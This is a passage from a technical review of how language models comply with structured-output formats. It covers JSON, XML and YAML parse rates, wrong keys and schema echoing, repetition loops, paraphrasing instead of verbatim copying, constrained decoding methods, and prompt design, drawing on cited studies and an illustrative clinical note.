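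| Model | JSON, open | JSON, targeted | XML, open | XML, targeted | YAML, open | YAML, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 | 94.4 | 41.1 | 81.6 | 29.9 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83.2 | 99.4 | 43.0 | 94.7 | 52.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.3 | 97.2 | 39.3 | 94.4 | 29.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 97.8 | 54.2 | 96.9 | 23.4 | 92.2 |
| Mistral 8B | 81.3 | 96.0 | 57.9 | 89.1 | 47.7 | 80.4 |
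| Phi-4 (14B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.7 | 98.4 | 44.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.1 | 99.4 | 43.0 | 97.2 | 47.7 | 97.5 |

JSON was the most reliable format for every model, with both open and targeted prompts. Averaged over the seven models, open prompts produced output that parsed 85% of the time in JSON, 49% in XML and 39% in YAML. With targeted prompts, the averages were 98%, 93% and 88%. Targeting the prompt made a bigger difference than anything else in the study. It helped Llama 3.1 8B most, raising its JSON parse rate from 59.8% to 97.8%.

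XML and YAML did badly partly because of the set-up. An XML tag can't begin with a digit or contain a space, and the open prompt let the models invent names such as "24_hour_events". A fixed list of field names would prevent that. In the dataset, patients' names had been replaced with marks containing asterisks, which a YAML parser reads as syntax. A hospital's own notes wouldn't contain those marks. But YAML can also break for other reasons, such as colons inside unquoted text, and larger models have trouble with it too. When Laskar and colleagues asked for YAML instead of JSON, compliance fell from 100% to 97% for GPT-4o, 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

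Parseability varied somewhat with the type of note. It was highest for nursing notes, the shortest at about 490 words, and lowest for physician notes with the open prompt. Discharge summaries are the longest, at about 1,300 words, but in a statistical model that held length constant, their odds of parsing were about 1.7 times those of nursing notes. Neveditsin and colleagues attribute this to their regular headings and numbered lists. Physician notes pack laboratory values into strings such as "Ca++: 8.3 mg/dL", which need quotation marks in JSON. That explanation comes from reading the notes, and nobody tested it by rewriting them.

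Most of the JSON errors were small syntax mistakes. Models left values such as 128/68, 96% and 300mg without quotation marks. They omitted commas between fields, put a drug name in an object without a key, or closed the main object and started another. One output used a plus sign to join two strings, as in Python.

The other large group of failures was endless repetition. One model listed "Hepatic dysfunction" again and again, and another cycled through a whole page of symptoms. Loops like these accounted for 31 of the roughly 167 JSON failures and 218 failures across all three formats. Only Phi-4 consistently avoided them. Targeted prompts greatly reduced the syntax errors but not the loops, so the loops made up a larger share of the failures that remained. Outputs from which the program could recover no object, nearly all of them loops, were 45.5% of failures under targeted prompts and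 only 2.4% under the open one.

The study measured parseability alone, so these figures don't show whether the values were right.

### Valid JSON with the wrong keys

Later models have shown failures that a parser doesn't detect. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) gave five models 52 research articles from five fields, with 26 queries for each field. The queries ranged from a study's sample size to full records of variables, methods and effect sizes. The output had to contain a non-empty list under the key "answers" or "evidences", depending on the query.

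The models either handled one article at a time and then combined the results, or received all the articles from a field at once, which came to more than 100,000 tokens. The table gives the share of outputs that broke the format before any repair.

| Model | One paper at a time | All papers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.4% (240 wrong keys, 15 empty lists) | 16.9% (66 empty lists) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 41.5% (162 wrong keys) | 10.3% (1 wrong key, 39 empty lists) |
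| MiniMax-M2.5 (229B) | 3.1% (10 wrong keys, 2 not JSON) | 2.1% (1 wrong key, 7 empty lists) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4% (2 wrong keys, 5 empty lists) | 2.3% (3 wrong keys) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |

Each open model has 390 outputs per column, which equals 26 queries times five fields times three runs. An entry in the middle column therefore seems to represent one query across a whole field, not a single article.

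Both Qwen models always produced valid JSON, but the 9B model typically wrote "result" or "data" where the prompt called for "answers", so a program looking for "answers" would have found nothing. The content was often good. After Tan and colleagues recovered the broken outputs, the 9B model's F1 score on single facts about each study, working one paper at a time, was 66.6%, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5.4. Mastercard's 4B model failed in much the same way before fine-tuning.

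Empty lists are harder to classify. Tan and colleagues count them as format errors, but a model that returns an empty list under the right key has followed the format and missed the information. If empty lists weren't counted as format errors, the 9B model's error rate when given all papers at once would be zero.

Small models sometimes return the schema itself. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 government forms, nearly every one with its own schema. When Qwen3-VL 2B read the forms as images, it got only 34.2% of the fields right overall, but 91.5% on the forms where its output had the right structure. In many of the others, it found the correct values but wrapped them in pieces of the schema. InternVL3.5 1B more often copied out the schema and extracted nothing. The prompt had explicitly told both models to return extracted values and not the schema.

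Barzelay and colleagues traced this to the JSON Schema keyword "$defs", which lets a schema define a reusable part, such as an address, and refer to it wherever it is needed. The affected models produced non-compliant output 2 to 3% of the time with flat schemas and 68 to 69% of the time with schemas that used "$defs". Replacing each reference with the full definition raised Qwen3-VL 2B's score on the same forms from 27.4% to 91.8%, and InternVL3.5 1B's from 22.3% to 73.9%. Pydantic and similar libraries produce "$defs" by default, so a programmer can trigger the failure without typing the keyword.

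### What causes the failures

The "$defs" result is the clearest case of a measured cause, because the failure mostly disappeared when the researchers changed one thing. Most other explanations are inferences from the pattern of errors.

Chat training is the usual explanation for preambles and code fences. If people rate answers by how helpful they look in a chat window, training will favour a friendly opening, an explanation, and code in a formatted block. LLaMA-2's "I'm happy to help!" fits this explanation well. So does the finding that one example in the prompt removed most of the chatter, since the model could evidently give a bare answer but didn't by default. But none of these studies compared a base model with its chat version on the same extraction task, so the cause is still an inference.

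The error in the unquoted 128/68 probably occurs at the first token after `"blood_pressure":`, where the model writes a digit instead of a quotation mark, as it does for ages and doses in the same object. The next character in the note after 128 is a slash, which a JSON number can't contain, so the model can't copy the rest of the reading and still produce valid JSON. This too is inference, because Neveditsin and colleagues counted the errors but didn't record the token probabilities.

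Long objects offer more chances to slip. If an object needs $n$ structural tokens (braces, quotation marks, colons and commas), and the model gets each right with probability $q$ independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{valid object}) = q^{\,n}$$

The apixaban object has 27 punctuation marks of this kind, and an object with six or seven text fields has about 40.

| Structural tokens | 99.5% right each time | 99.9% right each time |
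|---|---|---|
| 27 | 87% | 97% |
| 40 | 82% | 96% |
| 400 | 13% | 67% |

An error rate of one in 200 per token spoils nearly a fifth of the 40-token objects. Because errors accumulate across tokens, a small improvement in the model can have a large effect on compliance.

But real errors aren't independent. Most structural tokens, such as the colon after a field name, are nearly certain, so errors are concentrated at the few points where more than one token is plausible. A model that habitually adds a code fence spoils every object, regardless of length. Qwen3.5 9B's wrong keys came from one bad choice near the start, not from compounding errors.

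Some evidence does suggest that errors accumulate. Of the 31 trailing commas that Ferguson and colleagues found, 20 were in the company filings, which had by far the longest schema. Even there, only Claude and Gemini models made this error, so the model family also mattered. Grothey and colleagues ran their open models twice on the same reports, and between 29% and 100% of the invalid outputs in the second run came from reports that hadn't failed in the first. They concluded that the problem lay in generating JSON and not in particular reports. That is mostly right, but if failures were purely random and occurred at a rate of at most 54%, at least 46% of the second run's invalid outputs should have come from reports that hadn't failed before. The lowest share was only 29%, which suggests that some reports were harder than others.

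Small models probably get stuck repeating themselves because each repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely, and greedy decoding never picks a less likely token that could end the loop. Neveditsin and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so their results can't show whether sampling would have broken the loops. Output is truncated when it reaches the length limit set by the user. This often happens because of a loop, but a long correct record can also reach the limit.

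Long inputs affect format compliance less than people tend to assume. In the clinical-note study, the correlation between note length and parseability was only −0.08 (−0.12 with the open prompt). With note type held constant, each additional 1,000 words cut the odds of a parseable output by a little over half. Longer notes also contain more to extract, so the cause may be output length, which the researchers didn't analyse separately. Tan and colleagues' models broke the format less often when given all the papers at once than when given one at a time, even though the inputs were roughly ten times as long. The two procedures used different prompts, though, so this doesn't show that long inputs help.

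Very small models can do worse on the later fields of a schema. Barzelay and colleagues found that the 800-million-parameter version of h2oVL Mississippi left 52% of fields empty and was 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of the fields as on the last. The 2-billion-parameter version left 27% empty and was 1.4 times as accurate on the first quarter as on the last.

There is little evidence for the common view that deep nesting causes format errors. Qwen3-VL 2B scored almost as well on nested schemas with the "$defs" definitions written out as it did on flat schemas. So the notation caused most of the drop in score, at least for forms that rarely nest more than two levels. Neveditsin and colleagues saw wrongly nested objects but did not measure how the risk grows with depth.

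Training a model for a specialized field may make it worse at formatting its output. *Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports* (Danhauser, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 invented German doctors' letters. Llama3-Med42-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, scored 74.5 out of 100, compared with 82.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and between 71.6 and 73.3 for the three 8B models. The medical model sometimes returned invalid JSON, which counted as wrong on every question.

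The letters stated the child's weight plainly. Llama 3.1 70B extracted it correctly every time and the medical model 89.8% of the time, so at most about 10% of the medical model's outputs can have been invalid. If that many were, they would account for almost the whole gap between the two scores.

Danhauser and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. They didn't test this, and Med42 is based on Llama 3, not the Llama 3.1 it was compared with. Meditron3 8B, another medical model, scored about the same as the general Llama 3.1 8B. The failures are also puzzling because every model ran with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding can't complete an object if generation stops too early, so loops or truncation are at least as plausible as forgetting.

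### How far size explains compliance

Neveditsin and colleagues report that parseability rises with size, from 80.9% for the 3–4B models to 82.6% at 8B and 90.3% at 14B. They call the association modest. These averages pool all three formats and include only two 14B models. For JSON with the open prompt, the averages are 84% for the 3–4B models, 71% at 8B and 99% at 14B. Llama 3.2 3B scored 14 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B with that prompt, but three points lower with targeted prompts.

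Comparisons within one family are fairer, and most favour the larger model. Qwen3 14B did slightly better than Qwen3 4B in JSON. Qwen3.5 122B broke the format less often than the 9B model, but its failure rate was still 41.5%, which is very high for a model of that size. It uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, so the two models are closer in size than their names suggest. Gemma 4 31B, with a quarter of the 122B model's total parameters, had no failures. The difference between families was much larger than the difference between the two Qwen3.5 models.

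Size matters more among the smallest models. On the form images, InternVL3.5 rose from 28.2% of fields correct at 1B to 85.6% at 2B. Barzelay and colleagues place a threshold between 2B and 4B, below which bad formatting lowers scores more than misreading does, but their own results suggest the threshold is not strict. A 2B model fine-tuned for extraction scored 90.8%, while its base model scored 9.7%. The fine-tuned model also received a template of empty fields instead of a JSON Schema, which may have helped, since h2oVL also used a template and showed no schema echo even at 800 million parameters.

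Above about 4B parameters, model family and task details predict format compliance better than parameter count does. Phi-3.5 failed on 83.3% of the entities in the classification study, but 99.4% of its JSON parsed in the targeted clinical prompts, where the scoring program stripped code fences. Gemma 4 31B had a perfect record on a task that required one correct key and a non-empty list. On the more varied schemas in Singh and colleagues' benchmark, 94.5% of its outputs were valid, and Phi-4, which is less than half its size, did better.

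## Summarising instead of extracting

A common complaint about small models is that they "summarise" when asked for a value. People use the word for four behaviours, one of which is correct. The table shows each behaviour on the apixaban note, with the results of a schema check and a plain text search for the value in the note.

| Behaviour | What the model writes | Schema check | Search in the note |
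|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing what it should copy | `"blood_pressure": "normal"` | Passes | Not found |
| Merging several values into one | `"drug": "apixaban 5 mg twice daily"` | Passes | Found |
| Putting prose around the value | `"blood_pressure": "Her reading today was 128/68"` | Passes | Not found |
| Legitimate normalisation | `"start_date": "2024-03-12"` | Passes | Not found |

A validator checks the output against the schema, not against the note. The schema requires the blood pressure to be a string, so the paraphrase "normal" passes. The merged value is also a string, so it passes even though it puts the dose and the frequency into a field meant for a name. The validator rejects a sentence in the age field, which must be an integer, but accepts any sentence in a text field.

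A stricter schema helps with some fields. For blood pressure, a pattern of digits, a slash and digits would reject both "normal" and the full sentence. It would still accept a wrong value such as 182/68, and nobody can write a comparable pattern for a sentence quoted from a letter.

The text search, which only suits copied fields, makes a different mistake. It accepts the merged drug value because the note contains exactly those words in that order. The search measures verbatim fidelity, the degree to which an extracted passage exactly copies the source text, so it also accepts exact copies of the wrong words.

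### The evidence on LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B

LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B plausibly tend to summarise instead of extracting, but there is little evidence for this. The best counts come from Chen and colleagues' biomedical tests of LLaMA-2 13B Chat, and they cover prose around the answer.

Several other papers look relevant but concern a different task or fault. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (2024), LLaMA-2 followed the prompt exactly only 45.99% of the time, but the task was to write summaries and the fault described was writing too many sentences. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, also asked for summaries when they ran LLaMA, Mistral and six other model families on hospital discharge reports. When Wiest and colleagues first asked LLaMA-2 for JSON, before they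 added a grammar, the problems they reported were missing brackets and unescaped characters.

The scoring method can also hide when a model summarises instead of extracting. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* used Mistral 24.07 to extract facts such as a patient's code status (whether to attempt resuscitation) from clinical notes. It scored the answers by their cosine similarity to experts' answers, which measures how close two texts are in meaning by comparing vectors that represent them. A good paraphrase scores nearly as well as a copy, so the high scores for code status don't show whether the model copied or paraphrased.

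Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) state directly in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* that models told to copy passages sometimes omit words, paraphrase or invent text. But they are describing language models in general, and they don't report how often this happens. None of these studies counts how often LLaMA-2 or Mistral 7B paraphrases or merges values it should have copied, so the claim about those two models is still based on impressions.

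The closest measurement for a small model is of the next generation, Llama 3 8B. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) asked it to reproduce student essays word for word and put tags around the claims and premises. With instructions alone, it preserved only 33% of the text. One worked example raised that to 55%. On transcripts of American presidential debates, the example raised it from 22% to 26%. These figures don't separate rewording from other faults, such as stopping early or getting stuck in a loop.

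### Large models do it too

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on whether the habit is limited to small models. Kate, Rizk and colleagues gave 15 models 1,298 questions about long JSON responses from web services, such as hotel listings. For 580 of these questions, which they call extractive, the model only had to return one value. The prompt told it to give only the answer, exactly as in the data, and not to rephrase it or write a full sentence.

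On about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged 6 characters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote 1,044 characters on average. The model has 70 billion parameters, so large size evidently doesn't prevent verbosity. In the paper's one example, the extra text is reasoning rather than a summary. Asked how many rooms of a certain kind were available, the model correctly answered 20, then wrote several paragraphs about how to find the number. Software that removes a reasoning model's intermediate steps might have removed much of this text.

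The table shows exact-match scores on the extractive questions, first when the model answered directly and then when it wrote a short Python program to fetch the value. Exact match here ignores spacing and capitalisation.

| Model | Direct answer | Through a program |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 85.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 37.6% | 80.7% |
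| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

Granite, the only small model in these results, beat several models many times its size at giving a bare answer. The two 70B models located the value about four times in five when a program printed it, so the text they wrote around the value probably caused much of their loss on direct answers. Sometimes models added very little, such as "USD" on a price when the prompt had told them to leave out the unit, or a small JSON object containing the key and the value.

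Granite's direct score fell from 85.7% to 54.0% when the prompt included a schema of the web service's response. The schema may not be the cause, because the printed prompt that includes it also leaves out the sentence that forbids rephrasing. Claude Sonnet 4 did equally well with either prompt.

These results concern prose added around the value, and the source was JSON, where each value is already next to its key. They therefore provide little evidence about paraphrasing when the source is free text. Larger models also make that error, as the copying experiments below show.

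### Why a model rewrites what it should copy

The best-supported explanation is that a generative model can't directly mark a passage in its input. An encoder, an older kind of model, labels each token of the input, so whatever it extracts is part of the original text. A generative model has to write the passage out again, one probable token at a time, and nothing forces the copy to match the source. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) note in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models tend to "fix" text as they copy it, correcting typos, capital letters and even factual errors. In one of their examples, the source had the place name "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen, and Llama 3.3 70B returned "Saint-Gaudens".

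That correction is harmless to a reader, though an exact search will not find the result. Other corrections could do damage. If a doctor had typed 50 mg of apixaban by mistake, a model that returned the usual 5 mg would hide an error that a pharmacist needs to see.

Encoders avoid this problem, but they need training for each task and can still choose the wrong passage. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compared how well the two kinds of model find passages that answer questions about research papers. A small trained encoder reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, against 46.9 for a prompted Mistral Small. The encoder was more precise (65% against 40%) but found less of the relevant text (45% against 56%). In the essay task, however, two encoders scored well below the fine-tuned generative models.

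Instruction tuning may be another cause. Its example answers include many summaries, so a model may learn that the helpful response to a long text is a shorter one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Elguendouze and colleagues fine-tuned three models to copy and tag the essays. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, altered 0.23% of the text, and OPT 6.7B altered 0.89%. Neither had been instruction-tuned. Llama 3 8B Instruct altered several times as much. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the three models differ in many other ways, and the researchers attribute most of Llama 3's alterations to other causes. A proper test would vary the share of summaries in the instruction data and then count paraphrases.

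A vague field description can also lead a model to summarise. "Blood pressure" could mean the reading or the doctor's judgement of it, and a model that writes "normal" has given the judgement. *Semantic Span Annotation* (Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of definitions on eight large models, using 100 documents from each of five datasets. On financial filings with 139 specialised labels, definitions raised Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score from 8.8% to 57.5%. On one of two datasets of personal details, where labels such as "name" and "address" are self-explanatory, all eight models did best without definitions. These scores measure whether a model picked the right passage for a label, which is only part of the problem, and the study included no small models.

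When the required answer is long, models summarise in a different way, copying faithfully but leaving things out. Amar and colleagues found that when both the sources and the expected selection were long, models returned less than the task required. They then had nine models process one document at a time and joined the results. This clearly helped on the two tasks with the largest selections, which averaged 436 and 955 tokens, but made almost no difference on one task with short selections and slightly hurt results on another. The method would be easy to try in a hospital that needs to extract every medication from a long patient file.

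### Tagging, positions and matching

Semin and colleagues sort the ways of tying an answer to its source into three families. One is to have the model repeat the whole text and put tags around the passages it wants:

```xml
The patient is a <age>64</age>-year-old woman who started
<drug>apixaban</drug> <dose>5 mg</dose> twice daily on
<start_date>12 March 2024</start_date>. Her blood pressure
today was <blood_pressure>128/68</blood_pressure> mmHg.
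```

A program removes the tags and checks that what remains is the original note. The tags then give the exact position of each value, even if the same number occurs twice. The drawback is that a model must write out a whole discharge letter to deliver five values, and any copying error can make the later positions wrong.

In the second family, the model returns positions. In the note, "apixaban" occupies characters 48 to 55, so the model would return those two numbers and a program would cut out the text. The answer is very short, and the cut-out text is always verbatim. But a model reads tokens and has no direct way to count characters. Printing a position before each word of the input gives the model something to copy, though it clutters the text.

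The third and most familiar method is matching, in which the model returns a JSON list of the passages and a program searches for each one in the source. This keeps the answer short, but the search fails if the model changed a character, and it is ambiguous if the same passage appears more than once. An extra field for the occurrence number can resolve the ambiguity.

Semin and colleagues tested all three on four tasks: finding names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages, marking grammar errors in learners' essays, marking errors in translations, and an artificial word-search task full of repeated phrases. The models were Qwen3 8B, a 24B Mistral model, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. They scored answers with an F1 based on how many characters the predicted and correct passages share, which also requires the right label.

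Tagging gave the most consistent results. With it, Qwen3 8B scored 73.3 on names and 27.2 on grammar errors. Bare positions did badly everywhere. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 27.7 on names with bare positions, compared with 70.0 with printed positions. On grammar errors, printed positions helped larger models far more than the small one, raising Gemma's score from 9.4 to 48.3 but Qwen3 8B's only from 10.4 to 11.0. Matching was competitive on names. Where phrases repeated, the occurrence field helped, raising Llama's score on the word search from 48.5 to 86.5.

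Fine-tuning can make copying far more reliable. In the essay experiment, it raised the share of text that Llama 3 8B preserved from a third to about 92%. Elguendouze and colleagues give the remaining alteration rate as 7.2% in their text, but their table implies 7.9%. Most of these alterations, 5.6% of the text, fall into a group that includes loops and unrelated substitutions. Rewording, meaning substituted words, spelling changes and changed word forms, affects only 0.43% of the text.

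They traced the failures partly to their own decoding settings. A limit on output length sometimes cut the text off. A ban on repeating token sequences, which is a poor fit for copying because copying consists of repetition, sometimes sent the model into loops. A third setting allowed any token in the vocabulary at every step, which made substitutions more likely. When a small model seems to paraphrase, it is worth checking these settings before blaming the weights.

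The alterations also affected Llama 3's score. It scored 0.893 in the main evaluation, which leaves out tokens that no longer line up with the source. When the researchers realigned the texts and counted the recovered parts, the score fell to 0.845, below the 0.867 of an older system with hand-made features that Llama 3 had seemed to beat.

### Aligning the answer afterwards

If the model's passage isn't in the source, software can look for the closest one that is. Amar and colleagues do this with token-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into the other. For example, if the model returns "blood pressure was 128/68" and the closest passage in the source is "blood pressure today was 128/68", one insertion away, the software stores the source's version.

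Aligning the output to the nearest match in the note repairs small slips. It needs only the model's output, so it also works with hosted services. It can't repair a real paraphrase, because every word in the note is one substitution away from "normal" and the nearest match is therefore meaningless. A sensible system sets a maximum distance and rejects anything beyond it. Amar and colleagues similarly discarded passages they couldn't ground when they built their training data. Even with a limit, similar numbers can still be matched wrongly. If the note listed two readings, 128/68 and 128/88, and the model wrote 128/86, whole-word alignment would give no good reason to prefer either reading.

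Alignment does not correct the model's choice of passage, which accounts for most of the remaining error. Across six selection tasks, including finding evidence for medical claims and picking out key facts in news, Llama 3 8B with alignment averaged a token-level F1 of 41.9, while GPT-4 averaged 51.4. Fine-tuning the small model on synthetic selection examples raised its average to 45.7. With training data for the task itself, it scored 66.0 on the medical evidence task, against 58.6 for GPT-4.

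### Letting the model write only source text

The strictest remedy acts during generation, but ordinary constrained decoding does little to ensure copying because it allows any string in a string field. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) asked models to return a JSON list giving each passage with a few words of context copied from the source. The source didn't contain that context in 8.5% of cases, or in 9.2% when a grammar enforced the JSON format.

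LogitMatch, the method that Semin and colleagues propose, adds a constraint on the content of one field. It works in three modes:

1. While the model writes the JSON around the passage, LogitMatch doesn't interfere.
2. When the model opens the text field, it may only choose a token that occurs in the source. For the apixaban note it can begin "apixaban" but not "Eliquis".
3. From then on it may only continue with the text that follows in the source, or close the quotation marks.

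The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. The model may start to write "apixaban" with a different split from the one in the note, so LogitMatch accepts any token that matches the upcoming characters.

The gain depends on how unusual the source text is. On the learners' essays, which had non-standard spacing around punctuation, the Mistral model rose from 15.5 with plain matching to 23.0. On names, Llama 3.3 70B dropped slightly, from 81.7 to 79.8. LogitMatch also can't distinguish identical passages without the occurrence field.

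Semin and colleagues tried to constrain tagging in the same way but gave up because of tokenisation problems at the edges of tags. Štulc and Drchal solved these problems with software that tracks the model's position in the source text. At each step the model may write either the next piece of the source or a valid tag, and it may stop only after copying the whole text. The software finds the permitted tokens by searching a byte-level tree of the model's vocabulary, so a tag can open or close in the middle of a word. In the translation data, 22% of the errors begin or end inside a word.

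The experiment tested six open-weight models on six datasets. Without the constraint, 34.6% of outputs failed to reproduce the source. With it, 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%) failed. All 56 came from models that were reasoning before they answered, and the constraint does not apply to the reasoning. In 28 of these failures, the model used up its 18,000-token budget partway through the answer, and in the rest it never finished reasoning. Forty-six of the failures occurred on long inputs made by joining 64 sentences.

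Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in the study, copied text perfectly but was still inaccurate. The table shows its F1 scores with reasoning switched off.

| Task | Free tagging | Constrained tagging | JSON list with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 11.3 | 56.4 | 71.5 |
| Names in 12 languages | 22.2 | 58.6 | 78.0 |
| Answers in legal texts | 2.1 | 11.2 | 38.6 |
| Grammar errors | 0.7 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
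| Translation errors | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Toxic comments | 28.7 | 13.2 | 32.5 |

The constraint corrected many outputs that free tagging had corrupted, but the plain JSON list still scored higher on every task, even though some of its passages were lost. Larger models, however, did better with the constraint. Qwen3.8 27B scored 41.8 on the legal texts with constrained tagging and 17.4 with the list. Štulc and Drchal explain that a model copying the whole text must decide at every candidate whether to open a tag, and it opens too many. The passages it tags are also too long, averaging 138 characters on the legal texts, compared with 63 for the correct ones.

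For Qwen3 8B, neither constrained method is clearly ahead. LogitMatch scored higher on names (73.3 against 70.2) and grammar errors (17.4 against 15.7), while constrained tagging did better on translation errors (13.6 against 11.2). Constrained tagging adds little time per token but produces many more tokens, 3.6 times as many as the JSON list on the legal texts. Both methods need access to the model's token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

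Neither method can write "2024-03-12" for a record like the apixaban one, so the model has to copy "12 March 2024" and leave the conversion to ordinary code. The model can still merge several values into one field, since "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" appears in the source. LogitMatch was designed for a list, where a model that finds nothing adds no entry. If a fixed schema requires a start date and the note gives none, a model that may write only source text has to fill the field with some other piece of the note, unless the programmer also permits an empty string.

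## What prompt design changes

Changing the prompt is the cheapest way to improve compliance. It needs no training, and most of it works with any model. A first attempt for the apixaban note might look like this:

```
Extract the age, drug, dose, start date and blood pressure
from this note as JSON.

[note]
```

The model has to guess the key names and the date format, and whether to write "5 mg" or 5. It also has no instruction for a value that the note doesn't give. A more careful version could be:

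```
Extract five fields from the clinical note at the end.

age: whole number of years
drug: name as written in the note, without dose or frequency
dose_mg: size of a single dose in milligrams, number only
start_date: day the patient started the drug, as YYYY-MM-DD
blood_pressure: latest reading, copied exactly from the note

If the note does not give a value, write null.
Return only the JSON object. No explanation, no code fence.

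Example note:
Mr Olsen, 71, has taken ramipril 2.5 mg once daily since 3 May 2023.

Example record:
{"age": 71, "drug": "ramipril", "dose_mg": 2.5,
 "start_date": "2023-05-03", "blood_pressure": null}

Note:
[note]
```

The software can also start the reply with an opening brace, so that the model has to continue from there. The schema allows only a string for blood pressure and would reject null, so that field's type has to become `["string", "null"]`, as does the type of any other field that may be missing.

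This prompt is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Researchers have tested its parts, but on different tasks and often in combination, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

### A schema or a plain list of fields

A prompt without a schema can leave the model to guess the key names. Tenckhoff and colleagues benchmarked 22 open models in JSON mode, first without a schema in the prompt and then with a schema and a filled example. The number of exactly correct records rose from 2,271 to 6,800 out of 21,890. They didn't test the schema and the example separately, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

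A formal JSON Schema in the prompt is risky with the smallest models because they may copy it, and this still happens with 2026 models. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models for lists of items from 558 documents, such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, 36.6% of the outputs were unreadable, mostly because the model had written its answer inside a copy of the schema. A plain list of fields with a filled example, as in the prompt above, provides the same information without a schema to copy. This format is probably safer for models below 4 billion parameters, but the evidence is limited. Barzelay and colleagues tested h2oVL models with an empty template, which the models never copied, but nobody tested the same models with a schema.

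Models also treat limits in a schema as targets. In JSON Schema, the keyword "minItems" sets the smallest number of entries a list may have. Barali and Paudel looked at documents that contained fewer items than the minimum. Without a minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long. When the prompt showed a minimum of three or five, which nothing enforced, 55.4% were too long. In one case, Qwen3.5 9B had to list at least three requests from an email that contained one. It returned the request, the sentence after it and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

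Searching the source text for each entry won't reliably catch such padding, because the model copied about half of the extra entries from the document. Setting a maximum had almost no effect on the share of lists that were too long, but the models then missed more of the true items. For a list of medications, whose length depends on the patient, it is best to set neither a minimum nor a maximum.

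### One example or several

A filled example shows the model the key names, types and punctuation. The clearest measurement of its effect on format compliance comes from a large model, GPT-4. In *A Universal Prompting Strategy for Extracting Process Model Information*, Neuberger, Ackermann and colleagues (2024) wrote a long prompt for finding actions, people and objects in descriptions of business processes, then removed one part at a time. Without the format examples, parsing errors rose from zero to 919 and F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.37. The examples came from a different subject area, so they must have helped mainly by showing the format.

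The required format was unusual, with vertical bars between the values, and a model that has seen a lot of JSON should need less help with JSON. On a second task, finding relations between the items, removing the examples caused only one parsing error. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in process modelling, a popular technique, changed F1 by about 0.01 on either task.

For small models, the first example often matters most. Chen and colleagues found that one example was enough to stop LLaMA-2 13B Chat from ignoring the request on cancer abstracts. The benefit of further examples is less certain. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of prompting 15 open-weight models on about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. It ranked the methods by the accuracy of the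 extracted values for each of 105 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Times ranked first | Average gain over no examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6 | – |
| One example | 13 | 6.5% |
| Three examples | 28 | 5.1% |
| Three examples with worked reasoning | 10 | 8.2% |
| Majority vote over several such answers | 11 | 6.1% |
| A chain of smaller questions | 37 | 12.7% |

The gains in the last column appear to cover only the combinations in which each method came first, so a hospital that has to choose a method in advance should expect smaller gains. The chain of smaller questions, in which later questions depend on earlier answers, took 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds for prompting with three examples. Only four of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters.

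Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested one, two and three examples with Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA 3 8B on scanned forms and receipts. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of examples, and the two models responded differently. Anvari then kept the number at three, varied the examples across 20 non-overlapping sets of forms, and found that the choice of examples also mattered. Trying a few different sets on one's own documents is therefore worthwhile before adding more examples.

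An example in the prompt can also leak into the answer, as it did when Wiest and colleagues placed one inside LLaMA-2's instruction tags. Leaks are easier to spot when the example uses distinctive values. If the example mentions ramipril and the drug turns up in the output for a patient on apixaban, it clearly came from the example.

### Field definitions

Definitions in the prompt mostly affect the extracted values rather than the format. When Neuberger and colleagues removed the definitions of what GPT-4 should extract, F1 fell by 0.09, but there were only two parsing errors. Very short definitions lowered F1 by 0.04. Specifying the fields in advance helps with format, as the comparison of open and targeted prompts on clinical notes showed.

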